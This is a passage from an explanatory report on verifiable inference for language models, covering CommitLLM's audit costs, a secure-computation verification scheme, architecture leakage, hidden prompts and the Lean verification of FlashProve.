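CommitLLM, from the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems and the company LambdaClass, is for open-weight models. The host serves answers on its normal GPU software and keeps a committed record, which slows serving by 12 to 14%. The client can later audit an answer on an ordinary processor. For a 70-billion-weight Llama model, a routine audit takes 1.3 milliseconds per token, or about 0.4 seconds for a 300-token answer. Of the methods in this section, CommitLLM is the closest to being usable by a commercial host today. For a closed model, though, the developer would have to give the weights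 to whoever does the audit.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) adds a check on the answer for customers who already use secure computation to hide their prompts from the host. For one pass through Llama-2-7B, the check runs about 15 times as fast as the leading zero-knowledge method. Among other limitations, the protocols don't give the same guarantee as a zero-knowledge proof.

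### What outsiders can still learn

Hiding the weights doesn't hide the architecture. In FlashProve and zkLLMPoT, the checker has to know how many layers the model has, how wide they are and what each one does, because these details determine the equations to check. Song's design aims to hide them by padding everything to public maximum sizes, but it still uses a separate layout for each broad type of model, and a single layout for all types remains future work. A proof's size or arrival time could also reveal something about the model, so neither can depend on the secrets.

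Hidden prompts raise a similar difficulty, because the claim that the model gave this answer to the user's text alone is false if the company quietly added instructions. Song's design commits to the hidden text along with the weights and proves that the model gave the answer to the combined input. According to Song, FlashProve doesn't yet cover hidden prompts, hidden reasoning or conversations that carry secret state from one turn to the next, and most commercial assistants use at least one of these.

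Finally, somebody has to trust the software. Anthropic's collaborators used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify FlashProve's protocol. They also wrote a slow reference checker in Lean and a fast one in C++, and the two agreed on every test proof. But the team doesn't promise that its paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so, as Pogorelec notes, a person still has to read the Lean statements. An auditor can do this without the developer's help because the code is public.
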